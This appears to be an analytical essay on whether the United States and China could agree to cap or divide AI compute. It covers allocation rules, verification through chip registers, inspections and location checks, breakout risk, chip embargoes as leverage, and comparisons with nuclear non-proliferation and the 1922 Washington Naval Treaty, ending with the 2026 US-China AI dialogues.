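| Rule | United States | China | Others | Likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 75 | 15 | 10 | China, and states with almost no chips |
| Everyone cuts by half | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 | Both |
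| Equal cap at 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 at first | United States |
| Shares by population | 4 | 17 | 79 | United States |

A freeze would leave the United States with five times China's compute for as long as the agreement lasted, which is the obvious reason for China to refuse. But China might fall further behind without one. If the world's current stock is counted as 100 units, the United States has about 75 and China 15. If that stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and new compute is divided as it was in the first half of 2026, with 78% going to the United States and about 10% to China, the United States would have 254 units after a year and China 38. China would have more than twice as much compute as under the freeze, but the United States would have 6.7 times China's compute instead of five times.

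Beijing should sign a compute freeze if it cares mainly about the ratio of American to Chinese compute and expects that ratio to keep rising, and refuse if it expects Huawei to catch up. Washington should refuse if it expects the ratio to keep rising and sign if it expects Huawei to catch up. Both governments can reject a freeze because each expects to gain on the other, though they can't both be right.

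Both the United States and China would have reason to object to halving everyone's compute, even though it looks fair because it keeps the ratio at 5 to 1. Based on Stanford HAI's total, American owners would switch off about 6.4 million H100-equivalents and Chinese owners 1.3 million. American companies would bear most of the cost while customers were still waiting for chips. China would still have a fifth of American compute for four times as many people. Its firms would probably also lose more from each chip they switched off, judging by the high prices on China's grey market.

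Under an equal cap of 15 units, China gives up nothing and the United States gives up 80% of its compute. A government that counts a rival's gain as its own loss would also object to losing its lead, so Washington would be very hard to persuade. Dividing compute by population would be even harder to agree on, because it would cut US compute from 75 units to 4. China would gain only 2 units, while India, its neighbour and rival, would get about 18. Most of the world's governments would benefit from this rule, but they have almost no chips to offer in return.

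Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids dividing chips among countries. It sets the same limit on training runs for every country and lets owners keep their hardware and run existing models on it under supervision. This combination of an equal training cap and a near-freeze on chips may be easier to accept than either rule alone, since the United States loses from the cap and China from the freeze. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they think leaders would accept this if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. They also acknowledge that neither government was that worried in 2025.

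The problem of how to divide chips returns as soon as factories make more of them. The Executive Council may limit annual production, but only if the United States and China both agree, and the article that gives it this power has no formula for dividing the new chips. The draft also restricts research that improves chip manufacturing. Chinese manufacturers are well behind TSMC, and a ban that applied equally to everyone would keep them there.

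Growth in compute soon makes any fixed cap obsolete. Suppose the two governments agree on an equal cap of 15 units and take two years to ratify it. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the American stock would rise from 75 units to about 817. The cap would then require a 98% cut in that stock, rather than the 80% cut negotiators agreed to. A freeze would instead lead both sides to rush to install chips before its start date.

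### Choosing a unit

Negotiators would also have to decide what to count. Chips are easy to count, but an owner who replaces H200s with the same number of B200s gets 2.3 times the processing power. A cap on the number of chips would therefore suit the United States, which has better chips.

TPP, the measure in American export rules, corrects for this but leaves out memory. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either TPP or memory. Ten H200s are enough to exceed the memory limit, because each has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

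FLOP measures the work done in a training run rather than the hardware a state owns. A limit in FLOP lets a country keep its data centres, but inspectors then have to know what the machines are doing for months at a time. The count also depends on number format. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The United States and China would argue over the size of a compute cap even if TSMC could fill every chip order, because a cap limits compute on purpose. China objects to a freeze, and the United States to an equal cap, mainly because of their strategic rivalry. The chip shortage makes compliance more expensive, since an owner who switches off a chip loses revenue from a waiting customer. The shortage matters most for agreements to share chips. Unequal starting points and disputes over units are normal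 in arms control, but few weapons stockpiles have grown as fast as the stock of AI chips.

### What each side would have to reveal

An agreement that both governments accepted would still need checking. Under the draft treaty, monitors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site and also monitor the manufacture of its memory. Any plant they can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country submits a register of its clusters with their locations, the number and type of chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips.

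Checking how owners use their chips is harder, because the same hardware can run a permitted model or train a prohibited one. The draft relies at first on on-site inspectors, supported by tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of work the operator has declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical. Features built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think reliable versions are two to five years away. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off.

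The draft treaty's oversight rules would expose commercial secrets. A company that wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body would then pass everything it learns to both governments. The draft requires supervised access to the data and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away, which might stop someone from copying a file but wouldn't stop an engineer from remembering ideas in a rival's code.

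A register of data centres would also put military secrets at risk, because it is a list of targets for attacks like Iran's on Amazon's sites in the Gulf. The drafters see this as partly an advantage, because knowing where chips are makes it easier for governments to disable those of a state that breaks the treaty. China would have another reason for secrecy, because serial numbers would show which American chips had reached it illegally and could help American investigators trace the smugglers. A workable treaty would therefore probably need an amnesty.

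Belfield suggests less intrusive methods. A monitor could send coded queries to randomly chosen chips to check whether they were in use, without learning what they were computing. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check a random selection of chips for tampering. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though they acknowledge that other parties might find this unfair. Every concession to secrecy leaves the other side less certain about compliance, and military data centres are the sites it would most want to inspect.

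### How much a state could hide

Inspectors can only check the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten believe a treaty could control known chips, because inspectors can cut power to a monitored site as a last resort. They think it could also track new chips, because so few factories make them. They are much less confident about finding existing chips that a state has hidden.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. China's total is especially uncertain. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, while ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that it had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented machines. The two figures measure slightly different things, but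 the gap is so wide that American officials could not be sure a Chinese declaration was complete.

Large data centres are easier to find by satellite than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed the four smaller ones.

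Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that compute sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. But they can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is trying to hide them. The 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

The danger from a hidden site depends on the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, which gives:

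training time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Large clusters often run less efficiently than this, so the times in the lower rows are probably too short. Even so, a site of 10,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, though it poses little threat to a limit of 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues therefore want to register even clusters of a few dozen chips, although they admit that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They would supplement satellites with sales records, protection for whistleblowers, and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country.

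Better algorithms make secret AI projects harder to detect every year because they reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 hidden chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, far too few for satellites to find reliably. They therefore also want to ban research on better algorithms and have American and Chinese officials interview researchers. They argue that this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm, so this ban may be even harder to verify than the limit on chips.

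Inspection conflicts with secrecy in any arms-control treaty, and rivalry makes the conflict more serious because each government expects the other to use what it learns. The chip shortage has little to do with this problem. It may even make inspection slightly easier, since chips that are expensive and hard to get leave more records.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Some chips could help to verify their own location. In the method that Belfield considers best developed, a trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

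maximum distance in km = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. Moving a chip from Europe to China would delay its response by tens of milliseconds, rather than the few microseconds Belfield gives, so this way of checking a chip's location is more practical than he suggests.

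When a monitor checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal, a slow reply proves little, because busy networks also cause delays. The check is reliable only if the owner cannot copy the chip's secret key to another machine, which could then answer in its place. The check also does not show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without affecting the result. And it works only on chips the monitor already knows about.

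American lawmakers want checks like these to catch smugglers. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location check or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Inspectors for a compute treaty would face the same problem.

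The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A few weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American government audits. This suggests that Nvidia considers tracking feasible.

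In early December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the same pending defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act. If the act becomes law, it will give the United States practice in tracking chips, but it would need major changes to be useful for a treaty. The committee's text covers only chips abroad, and most of the world's compute is in the United States. Beijing is unlikely to accept a system that reports the location of Chinese chips to Washington and leaves out American ones.

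### Breakout

Even a small hidden stock can undermine a strict treaty. In a breakout, a state moves rapidly beyond an agreed limit, using hidden or newly built capacity. The advantage from hidden chips depends on how low the limit is:

gain from cheating = hidden compute ÷ cap

Cap of 15 units: 1 ÷ 15 = 6.7%

Cap of 2 units: 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

One hidden unit of compute hardly matters when both countries are allowed 15, but when both are allowed 2, it gives the cheating country 50% more than its rival.

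Suppose each government could tolerate a rival that exceeded the cap by 10%. Inspectors would need to detect a hidden stock of 1.5 units under a cap of 15, and 0.2 units under a cap of 2. One unit is 171,000 H100-equivalents on Stanford HAI's total, so these stocks are about 257,000 and 34,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller stock is well within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide at a single site. The larger one isn't, but a state could divide it among several sites. Stricter caps therefore need better detection, and the very low caps wanted by people who think AI is very dangerous would be the hardest to verify.

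A state can also openly abandon a treaty and resume training. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States could keep its 75 units for running existing models and China its 15. If the treaty collapsed, both could start training again once they restored the fast connections between their chips, and the United States would have five times as much hardware. China would therefore have reason to care about the division of chips even under a treaty that limited only training.

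Scher and colleagues write that if governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end the useful work that the chips do. They rely instead on monitoring, limits on production, and quick action by other governments. The time those governments would have to act depends on how many chips the treaty leaves in place.

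### Promises of future chips

Agreements that offer chips in return for compliance depend on the supplier continuing to deliver. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to begin with American allies and probably without China. To get chips, China would then have to follow rules written by an agency it did not belong to, and hope that its rivals kept selling.

He acknowledges that China might see this as hostile and that others might resent dividing states into those allowed to have chips and those not. He replies that American export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This was a reasonable answer in 2024. Since then, China's access to both the H20 and the H200 has opened and closed, and a treaty would have to offer more dependable access to be worth much.

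Even moderate doubt makes a promise much less valuable. Suppose China is offered 10 units of compute a year for five years, 50 in all, if it stops expanding its own chip factories. If it sees a 30% chance each year that the supply will end for good, the offer is worth:

10 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵) ≈ 19 units

If China's own new factories would have produced 25 units over the same period, it should refuse, even though the offer is twice as large on paper. It would also have to consider what happens afterwards, since a country that has stopped building factories can't quickly start again.

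Some verification tools would deepen distrust. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps sending them a coded permit. That would discourage smuggling, but it would also let a supplier disable chips that a customer had paid for. One remedy is to share control over disabling chips. In Scher and colleagues' draft, this power belongs to the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, so the United States could not act alone to disable China's chips. Brazil or India would have this protection only if it gained a seat on the council.

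The United States would also have doubts, because China could join, build up its chip industry with foreign machines and then leave. The draft treaty therefore approves chip sales between members by default but requires the council's consensus for sales of chipmaking equipment. That rule would protect the United States against such an exit, but it would also give Washington a veto over the machines China needs to stop depending on American suppliers.

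The chip shortage matters more here than it does for verification. If several independent suppliers had chips to spare, a country cut off by one could buy from another, and a broken promise would do it less harm. But American export controls would still block many of those sales to China, so more factories alone would not reassure it. The fear that a partner will leave once it has what it wants affects any arms-control treaty. But treaties that only limit weapons leave each side in control of its own, while a state that accepts chips in place of its own factories has less to fall back on if the agreement fails.

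## When scarcity makes an agreement easier

A country that depends on a rival's chips has good reason to distrust the rival's promises, but this dependence also gives states a way to enforce a compute agreement. Chips come from a handful of factories, so the governments that control those factories can count the chips, decide who may buy them and refuse the next delivery to anyone who breaks the rules. Governments can't control algorithms this way, because a researcher can explain one in a conversation and no government can take it back afterwards.

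People use "scarcity" to mean both that very few firms can make AI chips and that, in 2026, those firms can't make enough for everyone. The first would still be true if the firms doubled their output. The small number of suppliers makes it possible to refuse a buyer, and the shortage means a supplier loses little by refusing, because other customers are waiting.

### Chokepoints as a means of enforcement

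An embargo works only if every firm that could fill the order refuses to. Belfield compares AI chips with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments, restricts because they have both civilian and nuclear weapons uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Suppose each manufacturer has a 95% chance of respecting an embargo, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them respect it is:

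3 manufacturers: 0.95³ ≈ 86%

6 manufacturers: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

59 manufacturers: 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5%

Real manufacturers watch one another and answer to their governments, so the true figures would differ. But an embargo still gets much harder as the number of suppliers grows.

An agreement could also be narrow. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments could therefore limit them without restricting the chips in phones, cars or ordinary servers.

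Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile, because better ones soon overtake them. Suppose a country with 15% of the world's compute lost all its supplies, had no factories of its own, and the world's total kept growing 3.3-fold a year. Counting the original total as 100 units, its share would become:

after one year: 15 ÷ 330 ≈ 4.5%

after two years: 15 ÷ 1,089 ≈ 1.4%

A country under embargo could still use its old chips to train a model that a treaty forbids. It would fall behind the leading countries in AI long before it lost that ability.

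The shortage makes an embargo easier for manufacturers to accept because they lose less revenue. If Nvidia had unsold H200s and had to turn away an order for 100,000 of them at $27,000 each, it would lose $2.7 billion in sales. When chips are short, it can use the same memory for other customers and lose little. But the shortage also raises prices on China's grey market, which rewards smugglers and makes the embargo harder for customs officers to enforce.

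### Chip access as a reward for joining

Belfield wants to use access to chips as both "carrot" and "stick" to bring states into his proposed International AI Agency. The agency would also have a duty to promote research and share the benefits of AI, so that membership offered more than permission to buy chips. Governments could treat domestic companies the same way, letting a developer build up a very large cluster only if it accepted oversight.

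Members of the agency would have a selfish reason to withhold chips from non-members. If members regulate AI and a neighbour doesn't, developers may move to the neighbour, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. Refusing to sell chips to such a state protects the members' companies as well as the members' safety.

Some evidence suggests that governments will make commitments to get chips. The Emirates promised to build or finance American data centres, and Singapore offered to let American officials check how companies there use their chips. Both are small, rich states with no chip designers to rival Nvidia, so their examples don't show that China would make similar commitments in exchange for chips.

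How much pressure suppliers can apply depends on how much of a country's new compute they control:

leverage = imported compute ÷ (imported compute + domestic compute)

If a country could import 10 units a year and makes 2 itself, suppliers can withhold 10 ÷ 12, or 83%, of its new compute. If it makes 10, they can withhold half, and if it makes 30, only a quarter. Suppliers therefore lose leverage as the country's own production grows, even if they keep all their customers.

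Using the leverage also tends to reduce it. The day after the United States announced its November 2026 rule on rented compute, shares in the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt the firms that use chips and help the firm that makes them. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said Beijing's priority was to wean the country off American technology within two or three years. However, the rise in SMIC's shares reflects only what investors expect, and the company still has to obtain the machines it needs to make chips.

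American officials disagree about how long the leverage will last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But President Trump said the same day, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

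If Bessent is right, the United States has time to offer China chips in return for limits on their use, but its comfortable lead gives it little reason to hurry. If Trump is right, the United States has more reason to make the offer soon, but China has less reason to accept. This exchange looks most feasible between those two situations, when China still needs the chips but Washington can already see that it won't always need them.

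### The charge of running a cartel

The United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chokepoints, so they would write the rules. Other countries could see the arrangement as rich countries protecting their own position. China's Foreign Ministry already calls the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

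Belfield thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates might resent the limits. He points out that excluded states could regain access, and argues that any critic has to compare his proposal with the current export controls, which already affect the whole world and which he expects to last.

An economic cartel limits production to raise prices. Belfield's agreement would not limit production, so comparing it to a cartel is wrong when chips are plentiful. The comparison is more accurate during a shortage, because the members' companies would get the chips that outsiders were refused. A government in São Paulo's position, for example, could not easily tell whether the agency had turned it down for safety or because Microsoft wanted the same servers. Published criteria and reserved quantities for new members would help, but Belfield's proposal does not guarantee any country a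 specific number of chips.

He also wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling small and insignificant. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest it is neither, so this part of his defence now looks weak.

### Chips and enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should guard AI chips much as they guard enriched uranium. Uranium ore is common, but enriching it takes rare equipment and great effort, so governments that want to prevent new nuclear weapons concentrate on the enriched material. They record who has it and try to stop theft and illegal sales. The paper recommends doing the same for advanced chips, mainly to keep large amounts of compute away from terrorists and rogue states.

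They don't expect this to restrain the United States or China. For great powers they propose deterrence instead, in which each threatens to sabotage any AI project meant to give the other control. This division closely follows nuclear history.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI committed all parties to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their own arsenals, and both supported it because neither wanted more nuclear powers.

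In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group agrees on lists of goods that members should export only under certain conditions. It now has 48 member governments, including China, which joined in 2004.

The group has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Pakistan built a bomb using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands and parts that its agents bought from European firms. The suppliers did not agree on controls for goods with both civilian and nuclear uses until 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also explain why others do not.

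Developing countries have long complained that the suppliers restrict the trade that Article IV promised them. The complaint gained force in 2008, when the group exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, at the urging of the United States. States that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for access could see India get it without giving them up. Chip suppliers would risk the same complaint if they made exceptions for friendly states.

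The bargain is harder to apply to chips because the same H200 can serve civilian or dangerous purposes. A uranium supplier can provide fuel that won't make a bomb without further enrichment, since most power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5% and weapons usually need about 90%. The nearest equivalent for chips is to rent out time on ones that stay in the supplier's data centre, where the supplier can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. American companies can still rent compute to Chinese firms from data centres in the United States, according to The Business Times, so the November rule has left one such arrangement in place.

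Compute also differs from uranium in how quickly the amount needed can fall. Better algorithms may cut the compute needed for a given AI ability by a factor of three every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats about 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, and better engineering has not reduced that figure so quickly.

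Inspections might also take a long time to set up. Belfield points out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, settled on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms-control deals, and the first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence that each side gathered for itself.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The nuclear bargain restrained third countries. The rivals themselves accepted a ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922. It limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to these totals:

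| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference by proposing that Britain, the United States and Japan scrap 66 ships, built and unbuilt, many of which he named. The powers agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years.

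Japan had reason to refuse, because its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 50% stronger than the defender. They had asked for 70% of American tonnage:

American advantage if Japan has 70%: 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43

American advantage if Japan has 60%: 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67

By the Japanese navy's own rule of thumb, Japan would be safe with a fleet 70% the size of America's and in danger at 60%. Japan accepted 60% partly because the navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, also thought that Japan would fall further behind in an unrestricted race, because American shipyards could build so much more. In addition, American codebreakers were reading his instructions and knew that Tokyo would settle for less than 70%.

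Japan could accept the lower ratio more safely because the three Pacific powers also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including the American-held Philippines and Guam. An American fleet fighting near Japan would be far from repairs and fuel, so its advantage there would be smaller than the ratio implied. In Jervis's terms, the promise favoured defence over attack and so weakened the security dilemma.

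The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval officers could watch, and a few hidden tons would not have changed the balance. Even so, negotiators had to bargain over individual ships. Japan refused to scrap the nearly finished *Mutsu*, so the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

The powers kept competing in ships the treaty did not fully restrict. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the powers soon began building up to those limits. Another treaty in 1930 restricted much of what the first had left open, but many Japanese officers considered its terms humiliating. After invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan had less use for an agreement based on the assumption that it would fight only near home. In December 1934 it gave the required two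 years' notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

Katō's reasoning resembles the case for China to accept a compute freeze. A country that expects to fall behind may prefer a permanent second place to a worse one. The ratio gave Japan 60% of the American fleet, a better position than a freeze would give China, at about 20% of American compute. States with capped compute would probably shift their effort to algorithms, as the naval powers shifted to cruisers.

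The most important difference is that battleships earned nothing, so finance ministers welcomed a treaty that let them scrap some. AI chips bring in rent and customers, and their owners would lose income by switching them off. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, each country also relied on its own shipyards, so no party's safety depended on deliveries from another.

| | Capital ships in 1922 | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
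|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make them | Each of the rivals | A limited number of states | A few firms, mostly in the US and its partners |
| Civilian use | None | Power stations, at low enrichment | The same chips serve both uses |
| What restraint does to the owner's budget | Saves money | Costs little if the owner only wants electricity | Gives up income |
| How quickly a limit becomes outdated | Slowly, since ships served about 20 years | Hardly at all | Within a few years |

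Chips combine the drawbacks of ships and uranium for an agreement between rivals, since they make money and can't be separated by use. Their advantage is that their supply has a chokepoint, which ships lacked and uranium has to a lesser degree. The chokepoint helps whoever controls it enforce a rule on others. To restrain the United States, which controls it, China would need something the United States wants as badly as China wants chips, and its best candidate is probably its minerals.

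### Whether more chips would help

New factories would ease the competition between buyers. In Grieco's formula, k measures how much the United States minds falling behind. If k is 1 and new H200s for China displace chips for American buyers, the United States wants a shared benefit worth 4.4 times China's gain in compute. If supply is plentiful and American buyers lose no chips, the benefit only has to exceed China's gain.

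More supply would therefore remove about three quarters of the price in this example. The rest comes entirely from concern about the lead, which more factories would not remove. That concern could grow if a larger supply let each side build systems that frightened the other more.

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the AI boom. The chip market was loose at the time. Memory prices were falling, and in August Nvidia had taken a charge of more than $1 billion, mostly for stock and orders beyond what it expected to sell. Much of Nvidia's surplus consisted of gaming chips, so it does not prove that there was a surplus of AI chips. But Chinese orders were not causing American companies a shortage of Nvidia's A100 AI chips comparable to the shortage in 2026, so scarcity did not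 cause the original controls.

The warehouse full of H200s at the end of 2025 supports the same conclusion. Few American customers seemed to want them, yet the United States still capped exports in proportion to American purchases. Supply does matter to the other half of the argument, because without the shortage Congress would have had no reason to demand proof that sales to China left enough chips for Americans.

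More output from TSMC and Nvidia would preserve the chokepoint in chip supply, while more independent manufacturers would weaken it. A weaker chokepoint would make it less risky to rely on promises of chips, but it would also make embargoes harder to enforce. A government that wants an agreement therefore has some reason to prefer more chips from the same few firms, although China would see that preference differently.

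### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026, alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" in that title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

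Neither side's published account of what the November exchange would cover mentions chips. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, expected three topics, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Officials would discuss how to classify AI risks, since they could not report "major" incidents without agreeing on which ones counted. They would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The third topic was China's wish for more countries to take part in discussions about AI.

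Bessent's list overlapped with this one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them. He warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

Six days later the United States announced its rule on rented compute. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics said that Washington was presenting the rule as closing a loophole rather than as a new restriction, and that much depended on whether Beijing accepted the distinction. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*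 (2026) reports a protest by China's Commerce Ministry, which suggests that Beijing did not accept it.

Despite the dispute, Trump and Xi discussed AI three days after the announcement. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi called for keeping AI "under human control". But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be or when negotiators would draft them.

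These promises are easy to make because neither government has to give up a chip or open a data centre to inspection, and neither could easily check whether a person had approved the other's missile strike. Bessent, who built the dialogue, said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, so he also helped to tighten the restrictions and evidently considers them compatible with the dialogue.

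张, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next dialogue and says that officials were preparing it through the two countries' trade talks. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Because the same officials deal with AI safety, chips and minerals, the arrangement would make it easy to link safety to the other two, and also easy for a trade dispute to interrupt the safety talks. So far, the rule has made Beijing angrier without visibly ending the dialogue. Only weeks have passed since the announcement, so it is too soon to tell whether the rule has made China less willing to share information.

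### Calls for an agreed pace

Some leaders of the largest AI companies want governments to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and eventually cooperation between countries on the speed of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that both published further appeals for caution on 30 November. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, one of the three who compared chips with uranium and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay that month opposing a "handover" of society to AI.

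An agreement on the pace of AI development would probably need to limit compute or how companies use it, because a promise to go slowly is otherwise hard to check. The American and Chinese governments have discussed warnings and testing, which don't limit the speed of development. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

At a forum in Hong Kong, leading Chinese experts rejected the executives' appeals. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests.

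Their suspicion is understandable, since a slowdown agreed now would start with American companies ahead. But DonanımHaber's account shows agreement on some of the dangers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that AI systems had already begun helping to improve their successors. Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Governments could agree to that without dividing any chips, and it is close to what the incident channel is meant to do.
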